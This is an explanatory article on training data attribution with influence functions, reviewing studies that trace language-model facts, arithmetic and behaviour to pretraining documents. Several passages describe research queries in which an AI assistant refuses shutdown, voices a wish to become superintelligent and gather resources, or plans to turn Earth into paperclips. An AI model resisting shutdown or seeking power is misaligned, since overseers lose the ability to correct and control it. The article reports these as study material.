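# How many training documents lie behind a language model's facts, reasoning and behaviour

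## Influence scores and three meanings of "concentrated"

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to a given output. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters (billions of them in a large model) so that it predicts the tokens of an enormous corpus of web pages, books and code. During fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, often conversations, so that it behaves as an assistant. The model can learn facts, methods of calculation and ways of speaking at either stage, and its parameters contain no record of where it learned them.

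Researchers who trace outputs back to training documents want to know whether an output depends on a few documents or very many. According to a common summary of their results, factual answers depend on a few documents that state the fact, while reasoning draws thinly on many documents that show a procedure. This summary is hard to judge partly because "few", "many" and "thinly" can refer to at least three different measurements, and one output can score high on one and low on another.

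The unit of study is a query, which is a prompt together with the completion whose sources one wants to trace. In a factual query, the completion states something the model must recall. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington". In a reasoning query, the completion works through steps. One example in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) is a prompt to calculate (7 − 4) * 7, with a completion that finds 3 and then 21. In a behavioural query, the completion expresses a persona, goal or attitude. Grosse and colleagues study a dialogue in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses and states a preference for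 continuing to exist. These labels describe what a completion looks like, not how the model produced it. A model could in principle retrieve "7 − 4 = 3" in the same way as a president's name, and attribution is one way to find out whether it does.

### From retraining to a formula

An attribution score estimates how the probability of a completion would change if the training set contained one more or one fewer copy of a document. The direct way to measure this is to remove the document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the probabilities. That requires a full training run for each document, and the sample that Ruis and colleagues examined held 5 million documents.

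Even if retraining took no compute, it would not settle every question about influence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the leave-one-out comparison. Its result is highly sensitive to the randomness of training, so the difference between two runs may have little to do with the missing document. It also tends to miss the combined effect of documents. If either of two pages is enough to teach a fact, removing only one changes nothing, so neither page appears to have contributed.

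Influence functions, a technique from the robust statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, replace the retraining with calculus. The influence of a document z on a query is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the trained parameters and f(θ) for the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The document gradient, ∇L(z, θ), shows how fast the model's loss (its prediction error) on the document would rise if each parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula starts with a minus sign.

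H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's effect on the parameters in directions where the rest of the corpus constrains them tightly, and enlarges it where the constraint is weak. With a single parameter and a document gradient of −2, the parameter shifts by 0.2 per unit of document weight if the curvature is 10, and by 4 if it is 0.5.

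The query gradient, ∇f(θ), shows how fast the completion's log-probability rises with each parameter. Multiplying each entry by the shift in that parameter and adding up the products gives the influence score. The score is positive if the document moves the model towards the completion, negative if it moves the model away, and near zero if it moves parameters that don't affect the completion. Some papers, including that of Sindlinger and colleagues, omit the minus sign from the formula because they consider how removing the document changes the query's loss, but a positive score still means the document is helpful.

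The formula gives a rate of change per unit of weight, and one extra copy in a corpus of N documents has weight 1/N. When scores are scaled to one added copy, a score of 1 means that the log-probability of the whole completion rises by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.1. Researchers can also measure influence on quantities other than the log-probability of one completion. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any "behavior of interest" that is a differentiable function of the parameters. This is useful for behavioural queries, where the trait matters more than the exact words.

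### What EK-FAC approximates

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, that makes about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is far too large to store, let alone invert. They use an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) instead.

EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, which breaks one huge matrix into a block per layer. It then approximates each block by combining two smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and one describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million entries each. The "eigenvalue correction" is a further pass over data that re-estimates how much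 the gradients vary along each direction defined by the two matrices, and this adds another million numbers. A researcher fits all this once per model and can reuse it for every query. Grosse and colleagues apply EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and leave out the attention layers.

A second, conceptual problem is that the textbook derivation assumes training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, and the training of large networks normally stops short of one. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with a related, better-behaved matrix, add a small damping term, and accept a more modest target. Their scores estimate the effect of training a little on the document while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to their current values. In their tests, EK-FAC matched this target about as well as an older iterative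 method that takes far longer, and better than a plain product of the two gradients. Grosse and colleagues expect the scores to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

To test how well the scores pick out the right documents, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the documents that had a chosen property. They found that high-scoring documents were relevant on average but often lacked the property.

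Even with the curvature solved, influence scores require a gradient for each document. Computing these gradients for an entire corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so they process many queries in one pass, but that pass still covers only a sample of the corpus. In a web post on their study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues count a billion gradient products for 200 completions and 5 million documents. Every figure for how much influence "the top documents" hold therefore refers to the top documents in a sample of the corpus.

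### Per nat, share of the total, and overlap

Completions differ greatly in length. "George Washington" is two words, while a worked calculation can run to several sentences, and a longer completion has more log-probability for documents to shift. Ruis and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the completion's information content. A completion to which the model gives probability P contains −ln P nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. For example, a completion with a probability of about 1.8% contains four nats. The corrected score, influence per nat, measures how strongly an output depends on a document or set of documents, relative to the output's information content.

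Concentration is the share of a query's total positive influence that comes from its top-ranked documents. It does not depend on the size of that total. An invented example with four documents per query shows how far concentration and total influence can diverge.

| | Factual completion | Reasoning completion |
|---|---|---|
| Information content | 4 nats | 50 nats |
| Document scores | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
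| Total score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total influence per nat | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Share of the top document | 40% | 60% |

Per nat, the reasoning completion depends on its documents less than a tenth as much as the factual one does, but its influence is more concentrated. A low value in the per-nat row does not imply that influence is widely spread, because dividing all of a query's scores by 50 leaves their proportions unchanged.

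Overlap across queries is the extent to which the same documents influence different queries. Ruis and colleagues measure it as the Pearson correlation between the documents' scores for two queries. Suppose the four documents in the reasoning column, in the same order, score 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 for a second reasoning completion of 50 nats, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for a third, also of 50 nats. Both completions match the original in influence per nat and in concentration, but their correlations with it are 0.94 and −0.53. The correlation should be high if a document teaches a procedure that serves many problems, though Ruis and colleagues find that similar formatting of the completions also raises it.

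Concentration is the most easily distorted of these measurements. If the sample misses the document with score 0.60, the reasoning completion's top share drops from 60% to 50% and its influence per nat from 0.02 to 0.008. Noise also distorts concentration. If the sample includes a million irrelevant documents, half scoring +0.000001 and half −0.000001, their effects cancel, but a measure that counts only positive scores adds 0.5 to the total, and the factual completion's top share falls from 40% to 27%. Grosse and colleagues suspect that such noise makes their own shares understate concentration.

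### Power-law tails

With millions of documents, a formula summarises the whole upper end of the ranking more conveniently than a list of shares. Grosse and colleagues found that for most of their queries the highest scores follow a power law, in which the density of documents at score x is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, so large scores become rare more slowly.

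Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives what this implies for shares, using wealth as the example. If α is above 2, the richest fraction p of the population holds a fraction

W = p^((α−2)/(α−1))

of all the wealth. With α at 2.1, roughly the value for large American fortunes, the richest 20% hold about 86%. At or below 2 the theoretical mean is infinite, and the largest items in the sample dominate the total. For influence, the formula gives the share of the tail's total held by the top fraction p of the documents in the tail.

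The same law determines how score falls with rank. The fraction of tail documents scoring above x is proportional to x^(−(α−1)). In a tail of n documents, about r/n of them score at least as high as the one at rank r, so its score is proportional to r^(−1/(α−1)). Plotting score against rank on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −1/(α−1).

| α | Slope of the rank plot | Score at rank 100, relative to rank 1 | Share of the tail held by its top 1% |
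|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | −0.91 | 1.5% | 66% |
| 2.5 | −0.67 | 4.6% | 22% |
| 3 | −0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 22% | 4.6% |

So a steeper rank plot means more concentration. In a plot of how many documents exceed each score, a steeper line means less concentration, because the number of documents falls faster as the score rises. Ruis and colleagues plot influence against rank, while Grosse and colleagues plot the fraction of documents exceeding each score. Grosse and colleagues also give a formula with α as the exponent of that fraction, but their rule for when the moments become infinite fits only the density exponent, so their values correspond to the α in the table.

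Fitted exponents may be inaccurate. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range and that the common practice of fitting a line by least squares can give badly wrong values. In one of Newman's demonstrations, artificial data with a true α of 2.5 yielded an estimate of 2.26. For influence scores, an error of that size would raise the implied share of the top 1% from 22% to 39%. Grosse and colleagues also fitted only the top 500 of some 5 million sequences, so W describes how influence is divided among those 500 but doesn't show how much the rest contribute.

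### Why repetition lowers individual scores

Suppose a toy model learns the capital of an invented country by counting. At first the right name has a weight of 1 and all other names together have 99, so the right name has a probability of 1%. Each document that states the fact adds 1 to its weight. The first raises the probability from 1/100 to 2/101, a gain of 0.68 in log-probability. After a thousand documents the probability is 1,001/1,100, or 91%, and the total gain is 4.5.

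Removing any one of the thousand documents lowers the log-probability by 0.00009. An equal split of the total gain of 4.5 would give each document 0.0045, fifty times as much, but a leave-one-out score measures only what one document adds when the other 999 have already made the answer likely. The thousand scores therefore add up to only 0.09. Dividing by nats largely corrects the total, because an answer with a probability of 91% contains only 0.094 nats, but each document's share is still one thousandth.

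In a real network, this saturation is visible in the gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the standard training loss on a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01. It can enter an influence score twice, once through the words in the document that state the fact and once through the answer in the query. The inverse Hessian partly offsets the reduction in the score, because confidently predicted tokens also add little curvature, but the damping term limits this correction.

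Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of repetition by retraining, which is possible when the dataset is tiny. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand records were unique, and the other 500 formed families of five, each with one true answer and four copies in which one token had been replaced with a random one. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, about nine times the effect of the next most influential record. For records with near-duplicates, the reduction was 0.495, and the most influential record had only 1.3 times the effect of the next. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates about five times better, by a standard measure of textual overlap. Judging memorisation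 by individual influence scores alone would therefore rank these records below the unique ones, even though the models had memorised them better.

Those records were almost verbatim copies, whereas a fact usually recurs in different words. Yu and colleagues tested that case by fine-tuning a model on invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. They varied how many differently worded documents described each function, then measured what fraction of the N documents about a function appeared among the N highest-ranked. For EK-FAC, this fraction fell from 0.70 with one document per function to 0.45 with fifty. Part of the drop comes from averaging over whole documents, in which only a few tokens state the fact, but repetition makes each source harder to find as well as less influential.

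Pretraining corpora are full of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. Developers can remove exact copies, but that still leaves the many independently written pages that name the first American president. For a fact that common, each page should have a low influence score, even if the pages together are the whole reason the model gets it right.

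## The first large study, 2023: facts, role-play and shutdown

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues, based largely at Anthropic, computed influence scores for four research language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. By their account, the largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. They cut the pretraining text into sequences of 512 tokens, roughly a page each. They scored a sample of 5 million sequences to measure how concentrated influence was, and at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, for everything else.

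They publish 29 queries. Seven complete a simple fact, five work through a problem in mathematics, programming or physics, and six continue a famous quotation. Another six, which Grosse and colleagues call role-playing queries, are behavioural:

- *shutdown*: the assistant refuses to be shut down.
- *superintelligent*: asked about its goals, it says it wants to become superintelligent and acquire resources.
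- *paperclips* and *paperclips_large*: it plans the mass production of paperclips, in the second case by converting all available matter on Earth. Both echo a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit.
- *trade*: it turns down a deal that would make it slightly harmful now in return for being extra harmless later.
- *objective*: it describes its objective function as helping people.

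The other five queries are translations and unusual prompts, such as a request for a coded message. Many of the completions, including the shutdown refusal, came from conversations with an early AI assistant.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, places a model's outputs somewhere between splicing together a handful of training examples and drawing on millions. It reports that a small fraction of the data holds most of the influence, but that the influence of any single sequence is tiny compared with the information in a typical sentence. These findings concern different measurements, the concentration of influence and the size of individual scores, and the evidence for each has its own weaknesses.

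### Heavy tails and small scores

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If influence were spread evenly, they would hold 1%. The top 1% held most of the influence only at the upper end of that range. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000 sequences, so even the most concentrated query drew about half of its measured influence from tens of thousands of sequences.

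Grosse and colleagues studied the extreme top of the ranking by fitting power laws to the 500 highest scores of eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. They report three exponents, all small enough that the fitted law has an infinite standard deviation. They don't convert the exponents into shares, so the shares in the table come from a separate calculation that puts the exponents into Newman's formula.

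| Query | Completion | Fitted α | Share of an ideal tail held by its top 1% | p-value of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips_large | A plan to turn all matter on Earth into paperclips | 2.1 | 66% | 0.60 |
| shutdown | A refusal to be shut down | 2.28 | 37% | 0.92 |
| water | "hydrogen and oxygen", after "Water is composed of" | 2.57 | 19% | 0.01 |

The two queries with the heaviest tails are behavioural, and the next, *water*, is a simple factual one. This doesn't show that behaviour depends on fewer documents than facts do, because *water* is the only simple factual query among the eight and a power law describes its scores poorly. Its p-value, the fraction of artificial samples drawn from the fitted law that match the law worse than the real scores do, is 0.01. Clauset and colleagues advise rejecting a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or lower. The fit for *objective* fails the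 same test.

The exponents also vary among the behavioural queries. Grosse and colleagues report that the remaining five queries typically have infinite third or fourth moments, which places their exponents between 3 and 5 and the share of the top 1% between about 10% and 3%. *Paperclips* is one of those five, so two requests for a plan to make paperclips differ more in their exponents than *shutdown* and *water* do.

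The percentages also depend on treating α as the exponent of the density. Under the other convention, which the paper's printed distribution function uses, the three shares would fall to about 9%, 8% and 6%. An ideal tail also contains extremely rare, enormous scores that a real sample of 500 sequences will usually miss. If the scores in such a sample fell with rank exactly as the fitted laws imply, the top 1%, or five sequences, would hold about 27%, 19% and 12% of the total. The 66% is therefore not a measured share, though the three queries stay in the same order under each calculation.

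On the 52-billion-parameter model, individual sequences rarely score above 0.1 for these eight queries, and none reaches 1. Grosse and colleagues reason that a completion contains much more than 1 nat of information, so no single sequence, or handful of them, can account for it. They conclude that the model learned these outputs from many examples together.

This is persuasive for the long completions. If the shutdown refusal contained 50 nats, supplying them would take 500 sequences with a score of 0.1 each. It is less clear for *water*. A 52-billion-parameter model may well give "hydrogen and oxygen" a probability of one half, in which case the completion contains only 0.7 nats and a single sequence with a score of 0.1 would supply a seventh of them. Grosse and colleagues don't publish the probabilities, so readers can't check. Sindlinger and colleagues offer some support from much smaller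 models. They deliberately chose phenomena that ought to depend on specific training examples, and still found that interactions across examples played a considerable part.

A low score does not rule out memorisation either. Grosse and colleagues traced the six famous quotations to test whether their method could detect copying, and in each case the highest-scoring sequences contained the exact passage. All of the top 100 sequences for the opening of *Anna Karenina* contained it, but the highest score was only 0.009. The top sequence for a passage of the Gettysburg Address also contained the passage word for word, and it scored 0.452. Saturation would explain the low score for *Anna Karenina*, since a great many pages repeat the line. Here the text of the top documents, rather than the score, identifies copying, and Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical text for ordinary outputs of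 the assistant.

### What the top documents contain

Two selection rules shaped many of the examples below. The first excludes sequences whose influence comes almost entirely from one or two tokens. These often looked irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and normally displayed the highest-scoring sequence that remained. For each sequence, they divided the square root of the sum of squared token influences by the sum of the absolute token influences, and rejected the sequence if this ratio was above 2/3. The ratio is 1 when all the influence is on a single token, 0.71 when it is split equally between two, and 0.58 when it is split equally among three, which passes. They say they don't know whether the rejected sequences are errors of the algorithm or real influences. If some are real, the displayed examples make the model's sources look more meaningful than they are.

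The second rule, a filter for shared words, affects only a few of the examples. Grosse and colleagues narrowed the corpus to the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, before turning to unfiltered scans. The filter finds verbatim sources efficiently but misses documents related only by theme.

The sources for the inflation query, "Inflation is often measured using", completed by "the Consumer Price Index", largely fit the common summary. The top sequence on the 52-billion-parameter model is a jumble of economics exam questions that contains almost exactly this statement. All six of the highest-scoring sequences mention the index. Even on the 810-million-parameter model, the influential sequences for simple facts often contain the needed information.

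The results are messier for the query about the first American president. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers to describe the six highest-scoring sequences for each of seven queries, including any that the sparsity rule would reject. On the largest model, only two of the six sequences for this query state that George Washington was the first president. The top one discusses the television series *Doctor Who*, and the only link the crowdworker could find was that it calls an episode "the first of a series of specials". Others cover an early Islamic school and a committee of the Indian Congress party. The six scores range from 0.010 to 0.014, so the relevant and irrelevant sequences have similar scores. On the smallest model, the three highest-scoring sequences all mention Washington, and two identify him as the first president. Thousands of pages state this fact, and each may score so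 low that noise puts irrelevant sequences at the top.

Not every page that states a fact contributes to the model's answer. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sequences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and scored each one's influence on a query that ends in his name. Reworded sequences kept their influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, influence dropped sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, a sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions scored 0.116. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for a sequence containing only Mandarin.

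Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network represents text it has already read in its lower layers and text it is about to predict in its upper layers, so an update to one representation does not change the other. They add that full training might still connect the two phrase orders through changes that influence functions cannot capture.

For the behavioural queries on the largest model, the sources are stories and essays. The top sequence for *shutdown* is a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to abandon Hal, the spaceship computer, and one of them starts to think Hal is lonely. The second is a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert, face to face with a snake. The paper's opening figure shows a third text, in which the body and mind of a chronically ill person argue and get through the day. Only the third text came from the word-overlap search. The other two came from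 the unfiltered scan, so the filter can't explain why they rank highly.

Grosse and colleagues describe the shutdown sources as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a lifelike way, often with some desire for self-preservation. The full list of ten is more mixed. Four involve a machine that talks: Hal, a chatbot's stock of prepared replies, a household AI that won't let its owner out to buy a takeaway, and a machine from space answering questions on a forum. In another story, aliens debate whether to let humans "continue existing", a phrase from the assistant's refusal. An argument about bone-marrow donation and abortion shares the theme of consent, while a dispute over an unpaid truck has no obvious connection.

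The results for *paperclips* are similar. Three of the top five sequences discuss artificial minds with goals of their own, and two of those mention paperclips. Another is about the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, and the remaining one is an interview about abolishing suffering. Philosophers who write about superintelligence tend to be interested in these subjects too, so the model seems to associate the paperclip plan with a body of writing as well as with a particular scenario. The top displayed text for *superintelligent* is about why a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch. For *trade*, it is an article on designing a cleaning robot that won't cause damage while it learns.

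The 810-million-parameter model shows none of this. Its top sequence for *trade* after filtering is a comment on parody that shares the phrase "race to the bottom" with the assistant's answer. For *superintelligent*, the top sequence is a text about servers for *Minecraft*, a game where players gather resources and defend themselves. For *paperclips*, it is the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

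*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar result for the *objective* query on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Both EK-FAC and a rival method performed poorly, and shared tokens accounted for much of the influence. The trial ranked only 400 training sequences, which probably did not include a good source. More worryingly, repeating the EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

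The shift from shared words to shared themes also occurs with factual, mathematical and programming queries. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for *shutdown* and for *water* and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the two queries. The sequences had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size for both the refusal and the fact. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the source shown for the smallest model is a legal document about elevator clips, while the largest model's sources include worked solutions to other mathematical problems.

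Kinds of query do differ in which layers of the network carry the most influence. Influence is strongest in the upper layers, near the output, for simple facts and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. For role-playing queries it is also strongest in the middle layers, with some additional influence in the lower and upper layers.

Restricting the computation to one part of the network shows what those layers contribute. For *superintelligent*, the top-ranked text for the upper third is a management text about firms that "survive and thrive", a phrase the assistant also uses. For the middle third, it is the passage about the coffee robot. For *inflation*, the top-ranked text for the middle third is a survey of economic indicators that doesn't mention the Consumer Price Index. The model evidently also has knowledge of the topic around the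 fact, and the upper layers supply the exact phrase.

### Comparing scores across models and queries

The displayed scores fall steeply with model size, but they are not directly comparable because some don't belong to the top-ranked sequence. For *paperclips*, the score falls from 0.910 on the smallest model to 0.075 on the largest, but the 0.075 belongs to the fourth-ranked sequence, which Grosse and colleagues chose as an illustration. For *inflation*, it falls from 0.122 to 0.055, but at least six sequences on the smallest model scored higher than 0.122, presumably ones that the sparsity rule rejected. The crowdworkers' lists give a more consistent comparison because they leave nothing out.

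| Completion | Approximate length in words | Top score, 810M | Top score, 52B | Top 52B score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "George Washington" | 2 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| "Frodo Baggins" (who brought the Ring to Mount Doom) | 2 | 0.409 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| "the Consumer Price Index" | 4 | 0.190 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| Where a bullet goes without gravity or air | 48 | 0.366 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Refusal of the *trade* deal | 96 | 0.790 | 0.126 | 0.001 |
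| Calculation of a babysitter's pay | 100 | 9.924 | 0.375 | 0.004 |

Longer answers tend to get higher scores. Without a correction for length, the top source for the pay calculation appears to matter 27 times as much as the top source for "George Washington", but per word it matters about half as much. All three facts score higher per word than any of the three long answers. Words are only a rough substitute for nats, because some words are far more predictable than others, and six top scores are a small sample. Still, it would be misleading to use the uncorrected scores to rank kinds of output by their dependence on single documents. Length also distorts the comparison between paperclips and inflation. The paperclip plan has 82 words, so its displayed score of 0.075 on the largest model is about 0.001 per word, compared with 0.014 for the Consumer Price Index.

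The fall in scores from the smallest model to the largest doesn't by itself show that influence spreads over more documents as models grow, because concentration doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. Part of the fall also seems to come from noise disappearing. A score of 9.924 would mean that one more copy of the sequence, which is about a German politician, multiplies the probability of the babysitting answer by about 20,000. The next sequence is mostly website code. Another of the top six is also a page of code, and the best link a crowdworker could suggest was that it contains many dollar signs. Smaller models produce larger scores, some of them absurd, so the finding that no score exceeds 1 applies only to eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model.

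### Imitation or planning

A model that refuses to be shut down might be stitching together phrases without regard to their meaning. At the other extreme, it might be simulating an agent in detail and working out that shutdown would stop the agent from achieving its aims. Grosse and colleagues favour an explanation between these extremes. They suggest that the model imitates, at a high level of abstraction, how certain kinds of characters behave in its training text, and that it also learns from essays that describe such behaviour directly.

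They have good evidence that the model wasn't merely stitching together sentences from its training data. They found no near-identical sentences, even with the word-overlap search, which should have found any that existed. Shared phrases don't easily explain the desert story's influence, but the same list includes irrelevant documents, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one example.

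The case against planning is much weaker. Grosse and colleagues argue that if the refusal came from planning, one might expect documents about complex plans among the top sources, and there were none. They call this weak evidence, because a general planning ability could draw on so many examples that no single one would stand out. They then appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that imitation explains the results without assuming anything more elaborate. But influence scores are particularly unsuited to testing for planning. As they acknowledge, the method misses the formation of complex circuits, which a learned ability to plan would presumably involve. We would therefore expect a ranking without planning documents under either hypothesis. The ranking does support the narrower claim that stories and essays about AI and survival make this particular answer more probable.

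Even that claim concerns an exact wording. A document can score highly because it makes sentences like "I enjoy living and learning" more likely, regardless of what it implies about accepting or resisting shutdown. For example, the list of chatbot replies ranks fifth for *shutdown*, yet in many of its lines the bot denies having feelings, saying that it cannot hate and has no fear. None of the 29 published queries has the assistant agree to be shut down. Comparing such an answer with the refusal would show which documents favour refusing, as opposed to talking like a machine about its inner life.

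The scores may also be inaccurate. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with a direct optimisation of the quantity it approximates, using five queries that included *shutdown*, *paperclips* and *inflation*. This was computationally feasible only on the 810-million-parameter model, whose top documents make the least sense. There is no such check for the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced the striking examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in what the model does. This last objection is strongest for behavioural queries, which aim to explain what the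 model does.

Finally, the study traced the assistant's words using four other models, which were smaller than the assistant that refused to be shut down and had only been pretrained, while the assistant had also been fine-tuned. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their results as showing how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant chose it over another. They expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyse because its outcome depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later introduced a method for tracing a fine-tuned model's outputs back to its pretraining data, but its case studies cover factual knowledge and a stereotyped output, not self-preservation. To find out whether stories like Hal's give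 an assistant a lasting tendency to resist shutdown, researchers have to train models with and without such stories, as some did in 2026.

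## The 2024 comparison of factual and mathematical questions

The 2023 study covered only a handful of facts and worked problems. Ruis and colleagues systematically compared factual and mathematical questions, using 40 of each per model and completions the models generated themselves.

The researchers wanted to test a common suspicion that language models do mathematics by recalling each step as a separate fact. Laura Ruis, the lead author, writes in the web post on the study that she expected to find this. The model might instead have learned a procedure that works for any numbers. If it recalls the steps, the documents that state them should rank highly, and each problem should rely on different documents. The same documents should help with many problems, whatever the numbers, if the model applies a procedure, and each document should contribute only a little to each problem.

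### Models, documents and questions

The models have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, belong to Cohere's Command R series and were trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues went through that data in training order and drew six documents at random from each batch. The sample contained 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, with roughly the same mix of sources as the full corpus. As in the 2023 study, the scores leave out the attention layers.

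The reasoning queries come from three tasks. The 7B model solved 20 two-step arithmetic problems with numbers up to 20. The 35B model solved 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both models calculated the slopes of the same 20 lines, each given by two points with coordinates up to 100. No problem had a fraction as its answer, and each model had scored at least 80% on a larger trial of each of its tasks. The prompts asked for step-by-step answers, and the influence scores are for the whole worked answer, not just the final number.

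Each model answered half of its 40 factual questions correctly and half incorrectly. Sixteen of the questions were the same for both models. The 35B model's questions were more obscure overall and included one about the year the Beinecke Library opened.

Another 20 control queries per model resemble the factual or reasoning queries but require neither recall nor calculation. One gives the name and height of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog and then asks for both. Another states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope.

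The completions came from versions of the models that Cohere had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ruis and colleagues computed the query gradients on these versions, but computed the document gradients and the curvature on the base models, which had only been pretrained. The influence formula assumes a single set of parameters, so using two means assuming that fine-tuning preserves a small change made during pretraining. The scores also don't account for what the models learned from the fine-tuning examples, which may well include how to lay out a step-by-step answer.

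Influence functions estimate changes in log-probability, but researchers studying reasoning usually care whether the answer is right. Ruis and colleagues tested whether influence also affects accuracy by fine-tuning a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which require arithmetic. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 examples at random. Removing the examples that scored highest on a plain product of gradients gave 43%. High-scoring examples therefore matter for accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. A similar test on pretraining data would have required far too much compute.

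### The same documents for different problems

For every pair of queries, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between their two sets of 5 million scores. In one pair, the 35B model finds the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), and of the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64). The two answers are identical except for the numbers, and their scores have a correlation of 0.89. The average correlation between factual queries is 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Scores for different mathematical tasks are also mostly uncorrelated, so the researchers found no sign that the same documents help with both slopes and equations.

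The size of these correlations is more informative than their statistical significance. Many are highly significant, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.001 would pass the usual test. To judge size, Ruis and colleagues took each group of queries and found the highest correlation between any member and a query of another kind. They then counted how many pairs within the group had a higher correlation than that.

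| Group | Model | Pairs above the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

The average correlation for linear equations is 0.16, and Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial similarities can explain most of it. The evidence for shared procedures therefore comes from the slope questions and, to a lesser degree, the arithmetic ones.

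Even for slopes, it's hard to tell how much of the correlation is due to the procedure and how much to the layout of the answers. The control query about the slope of −22 has an average correlation of only 0.05 with the 7B model's slope queries, which average 0.32 among themselves. But the control answer contains no coordinates, subtraction or division, so it differs from the slope answers in both layout and procedure. Two slope answers with almost the same wording and the same result, −22, but different line breaks have a correlation of just 0.55. Two control answers that involve no calculation, one about 21 kids in a bus and the other about 132 marbles in a jar, reach 0.38. Layout can evidently produce a fair amount of correlation by itself. Separating the two influences would require testing the same calculation in several styles and several calculations in the same style.

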